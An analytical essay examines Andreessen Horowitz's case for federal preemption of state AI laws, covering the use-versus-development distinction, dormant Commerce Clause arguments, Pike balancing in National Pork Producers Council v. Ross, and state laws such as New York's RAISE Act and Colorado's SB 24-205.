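# Andreessen Horowitz's case for federal preemption of state AI laws

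## What Andreessen Horowitz proposes for Congress and the states

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an American venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, including many that build or use artificial intelligence. Since early 2025, it has urged lawmakers to have Congress write the rules for building AI models and the states punish harmful uses of them.

The proposed split between Congress and the states depends on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, so Congress can pass a statute that names the kinds of state law it overrides. Courts also sometimes infer preemption when federal rules cover a field so thoroughly that they leave no room for state rules. The firm also claims that a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause bars some state AI laws even when Congress has not acted, but the proposed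 split requires only an act of Congress.

The firm has a large financial stake in the outcome. It raised $15 billion in January 2026, including $1.7 billion each for a fund that backs apps and one that backs infrastructure, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). TechCrunch's *The Venture Firm That Ate Silicon Valley Just Raised Another $15 Billion* reported that the firm manages more than $90 billion. In July 2024, its founders set out their politics in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), which called bad government policy the top threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups.

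Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy speak for Andreessen Horowitz on AI law. Perault, the head of AI policy, worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2019 and joined the firm in November 2024. Ramaswamy, the chief legal and policy officer, oversees its legal, compliance and government affairs work, according to The AI Policy Podcast's *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy, Matt Perault* (2026). Perault is open about the firm's financial interest. In a 2025 a16z podcast episode, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, he argued that because its funds run for ten years, the firm loses money if people come to see AI products as scams. This argument is fair for scams but weaker for harms to third parties, because startups don't bear those losses unless a law makes them.

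The number of AI bills in state legislatures has grown each year since 2023, but most do not become law. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted fewer than 200 in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, counted more than 1,500 in 2026. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 159 AI laws enacted in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found 210 bills in 2025 that could affect how companies develop or deploy AI, of which only about 20 passed.

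### Use, not development

Andreessen Horowitz's basic rule is that governments should regulate how people use AI, as they have long done with other technology. Perault makes the case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (January 27, 2025). He argues that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no separate regime for making hammers. Similarly, nobody put legal duties on TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to communicate over the internet, yet people who broke the law online were still held responsible. Fraud, discrimination and unfair trade practices are already illegal, with or without AI. In his view, enforcers lack capacity, so prosecutors need technical training and agencies need to share what they know. Perault leaves room for new laws that respond to a risk backed by evidence and whose benefits exceed their costs, including costs to competition.

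The hammer is a convenient example, because federal law does govern how manufacturers make many other products. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organization, noted in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the federal rules for medical devices are so intricate that Congress forbids states to add different ones. The history of regulation therefore can't settle whether an AI model is more like a hammer or a pacemaker, and the January post offers no test for deciding.

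A week later, on February 4, Perault took up the question of which government should act. Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, gave Congress:

- laws on the design, construction and performance of AI models
- liability for content and intellectual property in AI products

Federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission would take the lead in enforcing these laws. States would mainly enforce the consumer protection, criminal, civil rights and antitrust laws they already have. They would also keep responsibility for business registration and insurance, and could run "sandboxes", in which companies test products for a short time under modified rules.

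The two posts would bar states from regulating AI development and leave that to Congress, while advising Congress to do very little of it. *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI*, a 2025 Marketplace interview, summarized Perault as wanting regulators to stay far away from model development. The February list does not fit the January rule neatly. A chatbot gives a defamatory answer when somebody uses it, yet the list assigns liability for content to Congress. "Performance" is also broad enough to cover whether a hiring tool marks down older applicants.

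Perault gives three reasons for the division, and they don't all support the same line.

One argument is that state laws create a patchwork. Perault asks readers to imagine a messaging app that has to work one way in Florida and another in California. But state laws on AI use would split such a product just as badly as state laws on AI development. Engine makes this complaint about 2026, when legislatures dropped broad frameworks in favor of narrow rules for particular products and uses. A startup with users in a dozen states can now face a dozen sets of obligations. Taken at face value, the patchwork argument supports far more preemption than the firm asks for. A better version applies only to development. A company trains a model and then offers it everywhere, so one big state's rule about training can become the rule for the country, a concern a16z raises in *Who regulates AI*.

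Perault also cites competition with China, writing just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that alarmed Washington. He argues that American developers who spend their resources on state compliance will build worse products, and that users will then turn to foreign ones. Each step is plausible, but his post doesn't estimate how large any of these effects would be. Bullock, writing in November 2025, judged that the state AI laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers and called the fear of overregulation legitimate but speculative.

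The reason the firm gives most often is the burden on Little Tech. A large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, Perault writes, while a startup may have none and has to pull engineers off the product to comply with a new law. The obvious remedy is to exempt small companies, and Perault said on the a16z podcast that people often try to reassure him that a proposal covers only three or five companies. He answers that the firm wants many companies competing at the frontier, so rules for frontier companies would also apply to the startups it hopes will join them. This argument has some merit. But by Perault's own account, training a competitive model takes massive computing resources and high-level talent, and a startup that can pay for those can probably pay for a lawyer.

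### How the position widened

Perault complained on the podcast that almost everyone he meets thinks the firm wants no regulation. Over the rest of 2025, the firm's writings became more specific about what regulation it would accept.

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, September 2, 2025) gives New York bill S7263 as an example of a state law that polices harmful use without raising the kind of constitutional concern it discusses. The bill would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals such as doctors or lawyers. This falls short of an endorsement, but S7263 would be a new law written specifically for AI, whereas the February post had mostly asked states to enforce existing laws.

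The bill is also a less clear-cut example than the post suggests. According to the law firm Dechert, it would bind anyone who "owns, operates or deploys" such a chatbot and let injured users sue. Several of the largest developers run their own chatbots, so the bill would bind them as operators, and they would comply by changing how the model behaves. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the liability extends well beyond impersonation. The bill has not become law; LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists it as sent to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026.

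a16z sets out its proposals most fully in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published on December 17, 2025. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* places its release on the Wednesday of the week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which the AI Now Institute dates to December 11. The Roadmap has nine parts, several of them about spending on research, energy and training. It proposes three changes to the division of powers between the federal government and the states.

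It adds children's safety and mental health to the areas where states may enforce their own laws against harmful uses, and says that states may take the lead in insurance and education. It asks Congress to write "safe harbors" into any federal law, so that states can still regulate the use of AI and their courts can still hear tort claims, meaning civil suits for damages. And it proposes a national disclosure rule for developers of base models, which it compares to a nutrition label. A developer would state:

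- who built the model
- when it came out and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or license

Less powerful models would be exempt, and no developer would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights, the numbers that define a trained model.

The label's list is very short. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents to regulators, as Brennen describes. The label covers none of those subjects. For catastrophic risks, the Roadmap suggests that a federal office test and benchmark what models can do, including whether they can help with biological attacks or evade human control, but it would not require developers to test their models.

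The section on children goes further than anything in the January post. Providers would have to bar children under 13 who lack a parent's consent, offer parents controls for older minors, and write protocols for users who talk about suicide. These duties apply before any harm occurs. In September, Perault and Ramaswamy had criticized state bills for requiring safety protocols and similar procedures, so by December the firm's objection must rest on where in the AI supply chain such requirements fall and which government imposes them, rather than on preventive requirements as such.

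### Three cases

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that a House draft bill of June 2026 would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. How well a line between use and development works in practice therefore matters for drafting legislation.

A state can prosecute a swindler for fraud if he writes phishing emails with a chatbot. The case is harder if the victim also sues the developer for building a model that writes such emails too readily. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein and the policy researcher Dean Ball addressed this problem before the firm's posts appeared. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, counted many liability rules as regulation of the model. They wanted Congress to hold states to a rebuttable presumption that the user is responsible. The Roadmap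 preserves state tort claims without distinguishing suits against users from suits over how a developer built its model. If it covers both, a state jury can decide that a company trained its model negligently even though the state's legislature can't tell the company how to train it.

Under Andreessen Horowitz's proposal, clearly only Congress could impose a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, because that duty binds the developer and applies before the model has any users. If Congress preempted state testing laws and imposed no duty of its own, neither Congress nor the states would require the tests.

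The distinction between using AI and developing it is less clear for hiring tools. As the Roadmap notes, an employer who rejects applicants because of race or age breaks civil rights law whether a manager or a program did the sorting. But the employer usually bought the program, and the bias may come from training data that only the vendor has seen.

The Colorado General Assembly tried to deal with this in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about someone's job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, schooling, legal services or essential government services. It required developers and deployers, the businesses using the systems, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management program, complete an impact assessment every year, tell people when a system was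 helping to make a decision about them, and let them appeal an unfavorable decision, with human review where feasible. Developers had to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, and an explanation of how they had evaluated it for discrimination. Developers also had to report discovered risks to the attorney general within 90 days.

The developers' duties exist largely so that deployers can meet their own. The act required developers to give deployers the information they needed for their impact assessments. If a federal law struck out only the developers' duties, employers would still have to assess the systems they deploy but would have no right to the information they need from developers.

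Supporters of preemption have classified this act differently. Ball and Rozenshtein cited it as a law that regulates use, and thought states could reasonably differ about AI in job searches. Perault and Ramaswamy listed it among the laws that burden development beyond a state's borders. They also wrote that it had no provision limiting it to conduct or sales in Colorado. That is hard to reconcile with the act's definitions, under which "developer" and "deployer" each mean a person doing business in Colorado and "consumer" means a Colorado resident.

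The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original was due to start on June 30, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law's duties begin on January 1, 2027, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that they still apply to both developers and deployers. Developers must document intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. The law also sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer when someone sues for discrimination under existing law. The Senate passed it 34 to 1. After two years of pressure to cut the act back, legislators still found that they couldn't regulate the hiring decision without placing duties on the company that built the tool.

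### Harm without a culprit, and lines drawn too early

The firm relies on existing law, but most of that law applies after someone has suffered harm and depends on identifying a person who did wrong. With AI there may be no such person. If a chatbot tells a patient it is a licensed doctor, the patient is a victim even though nobody set out to deceive. State senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsors S7263, points out that a human who falsely made that claim would face criminal liability, and Law Commentary's *New York Senate Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots From Giving Legal* reports her view that existing law leaves a gap. Ball and Rozenshtein also point out that an attack may leave no record of what the attacker asked a model to do, so a court may be unable to tell how much the model contributed.

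The Roadmap's answer is for the Justice Department and other agencies to map how current law applies to AI, identify the gaps and recommend specific fixes. Congress may then need to fill those gaps. The Roadmap also calls for giving agencies the money and staff to bring cases. This is a decent answer for the fake doctor, since a legislature can make the operator liable once it notices the problem, and Perault and Ramaswamy accept that a state may do so. It works much less well for rare and very large harms, because filling a gap after a mass-casualty attack has exposed it is too late to prevent that attack. The firm's insistence on evidence of "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what already exists, also makes it harder to act on a harm that hasn't happened yet.

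Bullock's objection is about timing. He agrees with the firm that frontier AI development is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that, in an ideal world, the federal government would be its main regulator. But he argues that no one can work out the proper boundary between federal and state authority in advance, and that the United States has never done so for an important technology. Electricity reached homes in the 1880s. Cities regulated it first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress took charge of interstate transmission and wholesale prices and left retail sales to the states. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it preempted state laws on "rates, routes, or services" but left alone state laws on airlines' liability for damage to luggage, airport zoning and much else. In each case Congress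 displaced a narrow class of laws after it had seen what those laws did. The moratorium on state AI laws that failed in the Senate in 2025 would have displaced state laws before Congress had seen their effects.

In his February post, Perault liked the idea of a temporary moratorium because it would set a national approach while the technology is young, before state rules do lasting damage to competition, and would let states regulate again after a period of learning. Ball and Rozenshtein add that companies make AI investments years ahead, so a bad early rule can do harm that later preemption won't undo. Bullock grants that early rules can lock an industry in, but he argues that if states can't regulate, nobody learns which state rules work, and Congress loses much of its incentive to write its own. Perault cites the federal telecommunications law of the 1930s as a case of Congress acting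 to create a national market. That example seems to help Bullock, because Americans had been using telephones for more than fifty years by then.

Bullock wants preemption to match what Congress enacts. A federal law with transparency rules and whistleblower protections could displace state laws on those subjects, but little else. By that standard, the Roadmap's five-item label would justify overriding state laws that require similar labels, but not the California and New York duties on risk assessment and incident reports, because the Roadmap proposes no comparable duties for developers. Bullock does allow Congress to preempt a field and leave it empty, as it partly did with airlines, if it deliberately decides that neither level of government should regulate there. To meet that condition, the firm would have to argue openly that no government should require safety testing of the most advanced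 models.

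## The argument that state AI laws reach beyond state borders

Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional argument doesn't need an act of Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and since the early 1800s the Supreme Court has read that grant as also limiting the states. This implied limit is the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have drawn three principles from it:

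- A state may not discriminate against commerce from other states. New Jersey, for example, could not reserve its landfills for New Jersey garbage.
- A state may not burden interstate commerce excessively. Courts weigh the burden against the law's local benefits, a test called Pike balancing.
- A state may not regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders. This is the rule against extraterritoriality.

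The firm relies on the last two because, as Perault and Ramaswamy acknowledge, few AI bills openly discriminate against out-of-state companies. It also tends to merge them. Perault told a16z listeners that the September 2025 post focused on Pike balancing and treated effects in other states as part of the burden.

### Two readings of a silent law

The argument already appears in a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter dated August 2 to California state senator Scott Wiener. His bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The letter called the bill unconstitutional because its burdens on interstate commerce were "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". It added that the bill did not limit its coverage to developers that did business in California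 or dealt with Californians.

The letter argued that because SB 1047 did not say whether it applied outside California, courts would presume that it did not. It concluded that developers could escape the bill by leaving the state. The letter cited a 2020 case in which a California court refused to apply the state's labor law to a non-resident's work in other states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

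A year later, Perault and Ramaswamy drew the opposite conclusion from a similar omission. California's AB 1018 had no language limiting it to California developers or to models sold there, and they took this as a sign that lawmakers meant to set a national standard. The difference matters because a law that applies only within the state may drive companies out, but it doesn't regulate activity in other states. Allon Kedem, one of three appellate lawyers in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, gave some support to the 2024 reading, saying that state courts may interpret a broadly worded law as covering only in-state activity to avoid a constitutional problem.

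The 2025 post also objects that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would make a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about safety work that people do entirely outside New York. The act's coverage also depends on what a developer spends on training, wherever the training happens. Whether any of this makes a law unconstitutional depends on how courts treat a state law's effects in other states, which the Supreme Court addressed in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross.

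### What survives of the rule

California banned the in-state sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement. Most of the affected farms were elsewhere, and producers argued that the ban in effect dictated how farmers in other states raised their animals. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike the law down merely for its effects outside California. It reasoned that in a connected national market, many valid state laws considerably affect commerce elsewhere. It read its older extraterritoriality cases as condemning a much narrower set of laws, those that tie prices inside a state to prices outside it, such as laws that made liquor sellers affirm that they charged no less in neighboring states.

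California regulated the sale of pork in California. Paul Mezzina, another of the a16z panelists, compared this with a hypothetical California law against raising pigs inhumanely anywhere if the meat later reached the state. The effect on an Iowa farmer might be much the same, but California would then be regulating the farming itself. Mezzina thinks such a law would still raise serious constitutional questions.

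One federal appeals court has since struck down a law of roughly that kind. Minnesota regulated the prices that drug manufacturers charged wholesalers, even for sales in other states, if the drug eventually reached a Minnesota consumer. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the Eighth Circuit held that Minnesota could not control the price of wholly out-of-state transactions. The court rejected the state's argument that *Ross* had overturned the cases behind this rule.

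The ruling supports the firm's argument less than its post implies. It concerns prices, which the RAISE Act and AB 1018 don't set, and the Eighth Circuit's decisions don't bind courts in New York, California or Colorado.

*Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for the American Innovators Network, says states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within the state. At the other extreme, price-tying laws remain invalid. The memo calls the law between these extremes unsettled and says it is too soon to tell how courts will treat a state that directly regulates out-of-state conduct with some in-state effect.

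According to the memo, the size of a law's in-state effect is likely to matter. The memo describes a hypothetical North Dakota law that regulates AI development everywhere, based on the state's interest in "safe" AI, as legally vulnerable. Having some employees or customers in a state may not be enough to let that state regulate a company's work elsewhere, but significant effects on residents might be.

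A challenger could also look beyond the Commerce Clause, because *Ross* left open whether other parts of the Constitution stop one state from governing conduct in another. William Jay, the third panelist, pointed to the Due Process Clause, under which Idaho couldn't fine a Virginian with no connection to Idaho for drinking a pint in England. That example is easy because nothing happens in Idaho, but an AI model built elsewhere and used in New York is a much harder case.

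### The Washington developer and New York's RAISE Act

Perault and Ramaswamy imagine a developer in Washington State who releases an open-source model, one whose weights anyone can download, and someone else who deploys it in New York. They argue that New York could then hold the developer liable, even if the developer had forbidden use there, because such bans are easy to get around.

Whether a developer has to comply depends first on its size. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version lawmakers passed in June 2025, covered only "large developers", meaning companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 computational operations and over $100 million of computing to train, or a smaller model trained from one of those by "distillation"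 at a computing cost above $5 million. Perault and Ramaswamy's statement that "every open source AI model developer" would have to comply is therefore wrong about New York.

The firm argued in its 2024 letter that a $100 million threshold wouldn't protect startups, since several it had backed had raised more than that to pay for training. But the New York act counted only the cost of computing for final training runs, so a startup could raise far more than $100 million and not be covered.

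If the Washington company is big enough, the act could apply even if a stranger deployed its model in New York. The act covered any frontier model that someone developed, deployed or ran at least partly in the state, regardless of who did so. The company itself might also have deployed the model, because "deploy" included making a model "foreseeably available" to others for use or copying, and anyone who posts weights publicly can foresee that a New Yorker will download them. The statute's text supports the firm's reading on this point.

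Before releasing a model, the company had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through crimes that a model commits largely on its own. A developer who can't know whether the weights will reach New York would have to meet these requirements before releasing them anywhere. This is the best version of the firm's argument, and it is strong because the only sure way to avoid New York's law would be to release no weights at all.

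The post overstates the risk when it warns that a "plaintiff in New York" could get the release barred, because the act gave private citizens no right to sue under it. Only the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction or a penalty. Harm that a person caused with the model counted against the developer only if the developer's actions were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it.

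The definition of critical harm counted victims anywhere in the world, a separate weakness that the post doesn't mention. New York has an obvious interest in protecting New Yorkers from a biological attack, but its connection to a harm that falls entirely on people elsewhere is much weaker.

### How New York rewrote the law

Lawmakers added the provision on distillation before passing the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law on frontier models, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

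The amending act, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original text and replaced it. The clause on geographic scope stayed the same, but the duties changed a great deal:

| | Passed in June 2025 | After the March 2026 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $100 million in computing costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
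| Release of risky models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban; developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

If the Washington developer has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year, it now has to publish a short report when it releases a model. The report gives the developer's website, the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. It resembles the national label that a16z proposed in December 2025. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours, and may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties in the table apply only to the larger companies.

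Those larger companies have a new duty to regularly send a New York state office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models. This duty is closer to Mezzina's hypothetical pig farm than anything in the firm's example. It would apply even if a company's internal use took place entirely outside New York, as long as the same model were also available there. New York would answer that it is asking for information about a model its residents use, not telling the company how to run its offices. This kind of rule falls into the memo's uncertain middle category.

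### California and Colorado

AB 1018 regulated "automated decision systems" rather than frontier models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) described duties for developers and deployers of systems "designed or used" to make or facilitate important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care. Perault and Ramaswamy again use the example of a Washington developer, and say that one who trains a model at home and never does business in California could still face liability.

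California's law is very unlikely to reach a Washington developer if nobody uses the model in California. The developer has done nothing there and affected nobody there, and the presumption in the firm's own 2024 letter would keep the law from applying in Washington. But if a California employer downloads the model and uses it to screen job applicants, California has a clear interest in those applicants, and the words "or used" could extend the law to a developer who never intended the model for hiring. A court would then have to decide whether an unrelated employer's choice to use the model in California lets the state impose testing duties on work done in Washington. That dispute is real, but narrower than the one the post describes.

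No court will decide this argument under AB 1018, because the bill lapsed when the two-year session ended. The Assembly passed it 50 to 16 in June 2025, and the Senate shelved it that September. Senators revived a narrower version in August 2026. OCBC, a business group that opposed the bill, noted in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026) that the new version dropped developers' impact assessments and third-party audits. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* (2025) lists the bill as awaiting a Senate vote on August 30, a day before lawmakers were due to adjourn, with no later action.

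Newsom did sign SB 947, a separate law on automated decisions in the workplace, as Alajaji (2026) reported in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*.

The firm's claim that Colorado's 2024 act had no in-state limit is its weakest reading of a statute, because the act didn't cover a Washington developer who did no business in Colorado. The firm's best defense is that the act's definition of a developer limits which companies it covers, not where the regulated work takes place. By the reasoning in Arnold & Porter's memo, doing business in a state doesn't automatically let that state govern everything a company does elsewhere. But Colorado could point to the residents whose jobs and loans were at stake, which is a much stronger link than an office or a business registration.

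### Can a developer keep a model out of a state?

The main objection to Andreessen Horowitz's argument is that companies can now tell where their users are. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, raises this objection to President Trump's executive order on state AI laws, but it applies equally to the firm's argument.

In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal district court struck down a New York law on sexual material online. Publishers had no practical way to tell New York readers from others, so obeying the law meant changing what readers saw nationwide. The essay argues that this finding depended on technology that has since changed. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring certain pornography sites to verify users' ages, and acknowledged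 that the internet is no longer what it was in the 1990s. Companies now use geolocation and adapt their features to local law. *Paxton* was a free speech case, so it doesn't settle any Commerce Clause question, but it makes the factual premise of *Pataki* hard to defend for an ordinary website.

Geolocation is a good answer for a hosted chatbot, because the company runs the model on its own computers and can block New York users or show them different notices. Mezzina described a similar case, in which California wanted CNN to caption its online videos and argued that CNN could add captions just for Californians. Geolocation helps less when a state dictates how a company trains its model, since the company can't cheaply train another model for each state. The company can still withdraw from the state, and *Ross* counted withdrawal among the pork producers' options.

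A developer who releases downloadable model weights can block downloads from New York addresses, but someone in Ohio can download the file and pass it on, and the developer can't recall it. *Pataki*'s premise is therefore still true for open-source models. The essay discusses platforms and services, and its argument doesn't apply to a file that anyone can copy. Kedem drew the same distinction for the firm's own audience, saying that blocking by location may work for a website, but an open-source developer may lose any ability to separate one state's market from another's.

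The open-source developer could still lose. A state can reply that the developer chose a release method that gives up control, and *Ross* held that the Commerce Clause doesn't protect a company's preferred way of doing business. Arnold & Porter thinks a court might accept that reply. Andreessen Horowitz's best case is therefore a developer who releases weights, directs nothing at the regulating state and faces a law that could stop the release. New York's original act came close to creating that case, but the amendment removed the ban that could have stopped a release.

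### Frazier's argument from the equality of states

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law who has appeared on the firm's podcast, bases the limit on the equal sovereignty of states, a broader principle than the Commerce Clause. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he argues that California's big market gives it no more right to govern Texans than Delaware has. He distinguishes *Ross* on the facts, because a farmer can build new pens for the pigs bound for California, but training a second frontier model would be a "billion dollar undertaking". One state's training rule would therefore change or delay the model that everyone else gets.

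Frazier also objects on democratic grounds that Texans can't vote for California's legislators, yet would have to live with the AI those legislators allow. On the a16z podcast, he tied this to the Guarantee Clause, which promises every state a republican form of government.

The argument about training has force against a law that changes how companies build models, but much less against one that requires them to publish a safety framework, which a company can write once and post for everybody. *Ross* itself weakens the argument about equality. Iowa's farmers couldn't vote in California, but the Court still refused to treat the size and influence of California's market as a reason to strike down its law, warning that doing so would endanger many long-accepted state laws. Federal courts have also generally declined to decide claims under the Guarantee Clause, leaving them to the elected branches.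 Frazier thinks the founders meant courts to police such conflicts between states, but a challenger would have to persuade judges to depart from that practice.

In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Frazier concedes that scholars and courts disagree about which part of the Constitution forbids extraterritorial laws, and that the line is especially hard to draw in a digital economy. He still considers the ban enforceable, and cites a RAISE Act sponsor's hope of protecting the "city, state, country, and world" as an admission of overreach. But a sponsor's hopes don't change whom a statute binds. They would matter more if a court weighed the law's burden on other states against its benefits to New York, because protecting the rest of the world isn't a local benefit.

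## Weighing a state law's costs against its benefits in court

Andreessen Horowitz relies on a weighing test called Pike balancing, which comes from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970). Arizona had required a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes within the state, which would have forced the company to build a $200,000 packing plant it didn't need. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement. It said a law that treats local and outside businesses alike will stand unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Courts may also consider whether the state could have achieved its aim with less effect on other states.

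Before a court weighs a state law's costs against its benefits, the challenger must allege facts that plausibly show a substantial burden on interstate commerce, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court case about California's pork law. The producers lost at the complaint stage, so no court heard evidence on what the law cost or achieved.

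### How the justices split in Ross

The producers lost 5 to 4, but the five justices who voted against them disagreed about why:

| Justices | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Can a court weigh such costs and benefits? | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
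| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the appeals court |

Five justices saw a substantial burden and six thought courts could do the weighing. Only four held both views, and the producers needed five.

Justice Neil Gorsuch asked how a judge could compare economic costs to some people with moral and health benefits to others. He repeated Justice Antonin Scalia's comparison of such a task to deciding whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that courts sometimes have to compare unlike things, such as when they decide whether the government may order surgery on a suspect to recover evidence.

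According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), future challengers will need to allege that a law discriminates before a court will weigh its costs against its benefits. If so, Andreessen Horowitz's argument would fail against most state AI laws, since few discriminate openly. But Sotomayor, whose vote the majority needed, wrote that a Pike claim doesn't fail just because it doesn't allege discrimination, and the four dissenters also thought such claims could go ahead. The majority did warn courts to use "extreme caution" before striking down a state law on this basis.

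### The firm's summary of the case

Perault and Ramaswamy make two mistakes about *Ross* in their September 2025 post. They write that a majority found the burden on interstate commerce insufficient, but only four justices did. They also write that the four dissenters "would have invalidated the California law", but Roberts, in dissent, wanted the appeals court to reconsider whether the producers had plausibly claimed that the burden outweighed the benefits. The first mistake makes *Ross* look worse for AI companies than it is, and the second suggests that four justices were ready to strike down a law on the producers' allegations alone.

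The post also misstates the figures in the dissent, describing them as a price increase of "9.2%, or $290-348 million in aggregate costs". The producers alleged that the cost of producing a pig would rise by 9.2 percent at the farm, or a little over $13 a head. They separately alleged that farmers would need $290 million to $348 million in new capital, mostly to rebuild housing for sows. Neither figure is a price, and no court tested either one.

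Justice Amy Coney Barrett's position was narrower than Perault and Ramaswamy suggest. They count her among three justices who would have abolished the Pike test. She joined Gorsuch's opinion on this point, but she wrote separately that she would have let the producers proceed if a court could have compared the burdens with the benefits. Her objection was that judges can't weigh Californians' moral judgment about cruelty against dollars. Fraud losses and damage from cyberattacks are much easier to express in dollars, so by her reasoning a court might be able to weigh the costs and benefits of an AI law meant to prevent them.

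### Can AI companies limit their costs?

Gorsuch and three other justices found the burden too small, partly because the producers had choices. The producers could change all their farms, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there, and could pass some of the cost on to customers. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers, especially startups, lack such choices.

Andreessen Horowitz's argument is most convincing on whether developers can avoid a state's law by leaving the state. A developer who releases model weights can't keep them out of New York. Chief Justice Roberts took a similar harm seriously in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, where the producers claimed that the pork market was so interconnected that even farmers who didn't want to sell in California would have to comply with its law. He treated this as damage to the interstate market itself, separate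 from the ordinary cost of compliance.

The claim about splitting a product by state is weaker. Perault and Ramaswamy write that a company couldn't satisfy New York by describing only the risks its model poses there. They are probably right, but one document can serve every state. Incompatible demands from two states would be a serious problem, and the Congressional Research Service notes that *Ross* left open how courts should treat them. But the post doesn't name two AI laws that a developer can't both obey.

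On passing costs to customers, Perault and Ramaswamy point out that all the leading models have free versions, so "there is simply no price to raise". Many of the same companies also sell subscriptions. Perault and Ramaswamy expect judges to reply that giving a product away is just a company's preferred way of doing business. They answer that New York could then end free access to AI for every American. That would harm consumers in other states, which is the kind of harm Gorsuch found missing from the pork producers' complaint. But the post doesn't estimate the compliance cost per user or give evidence that any company would withdraw a free version because of it.

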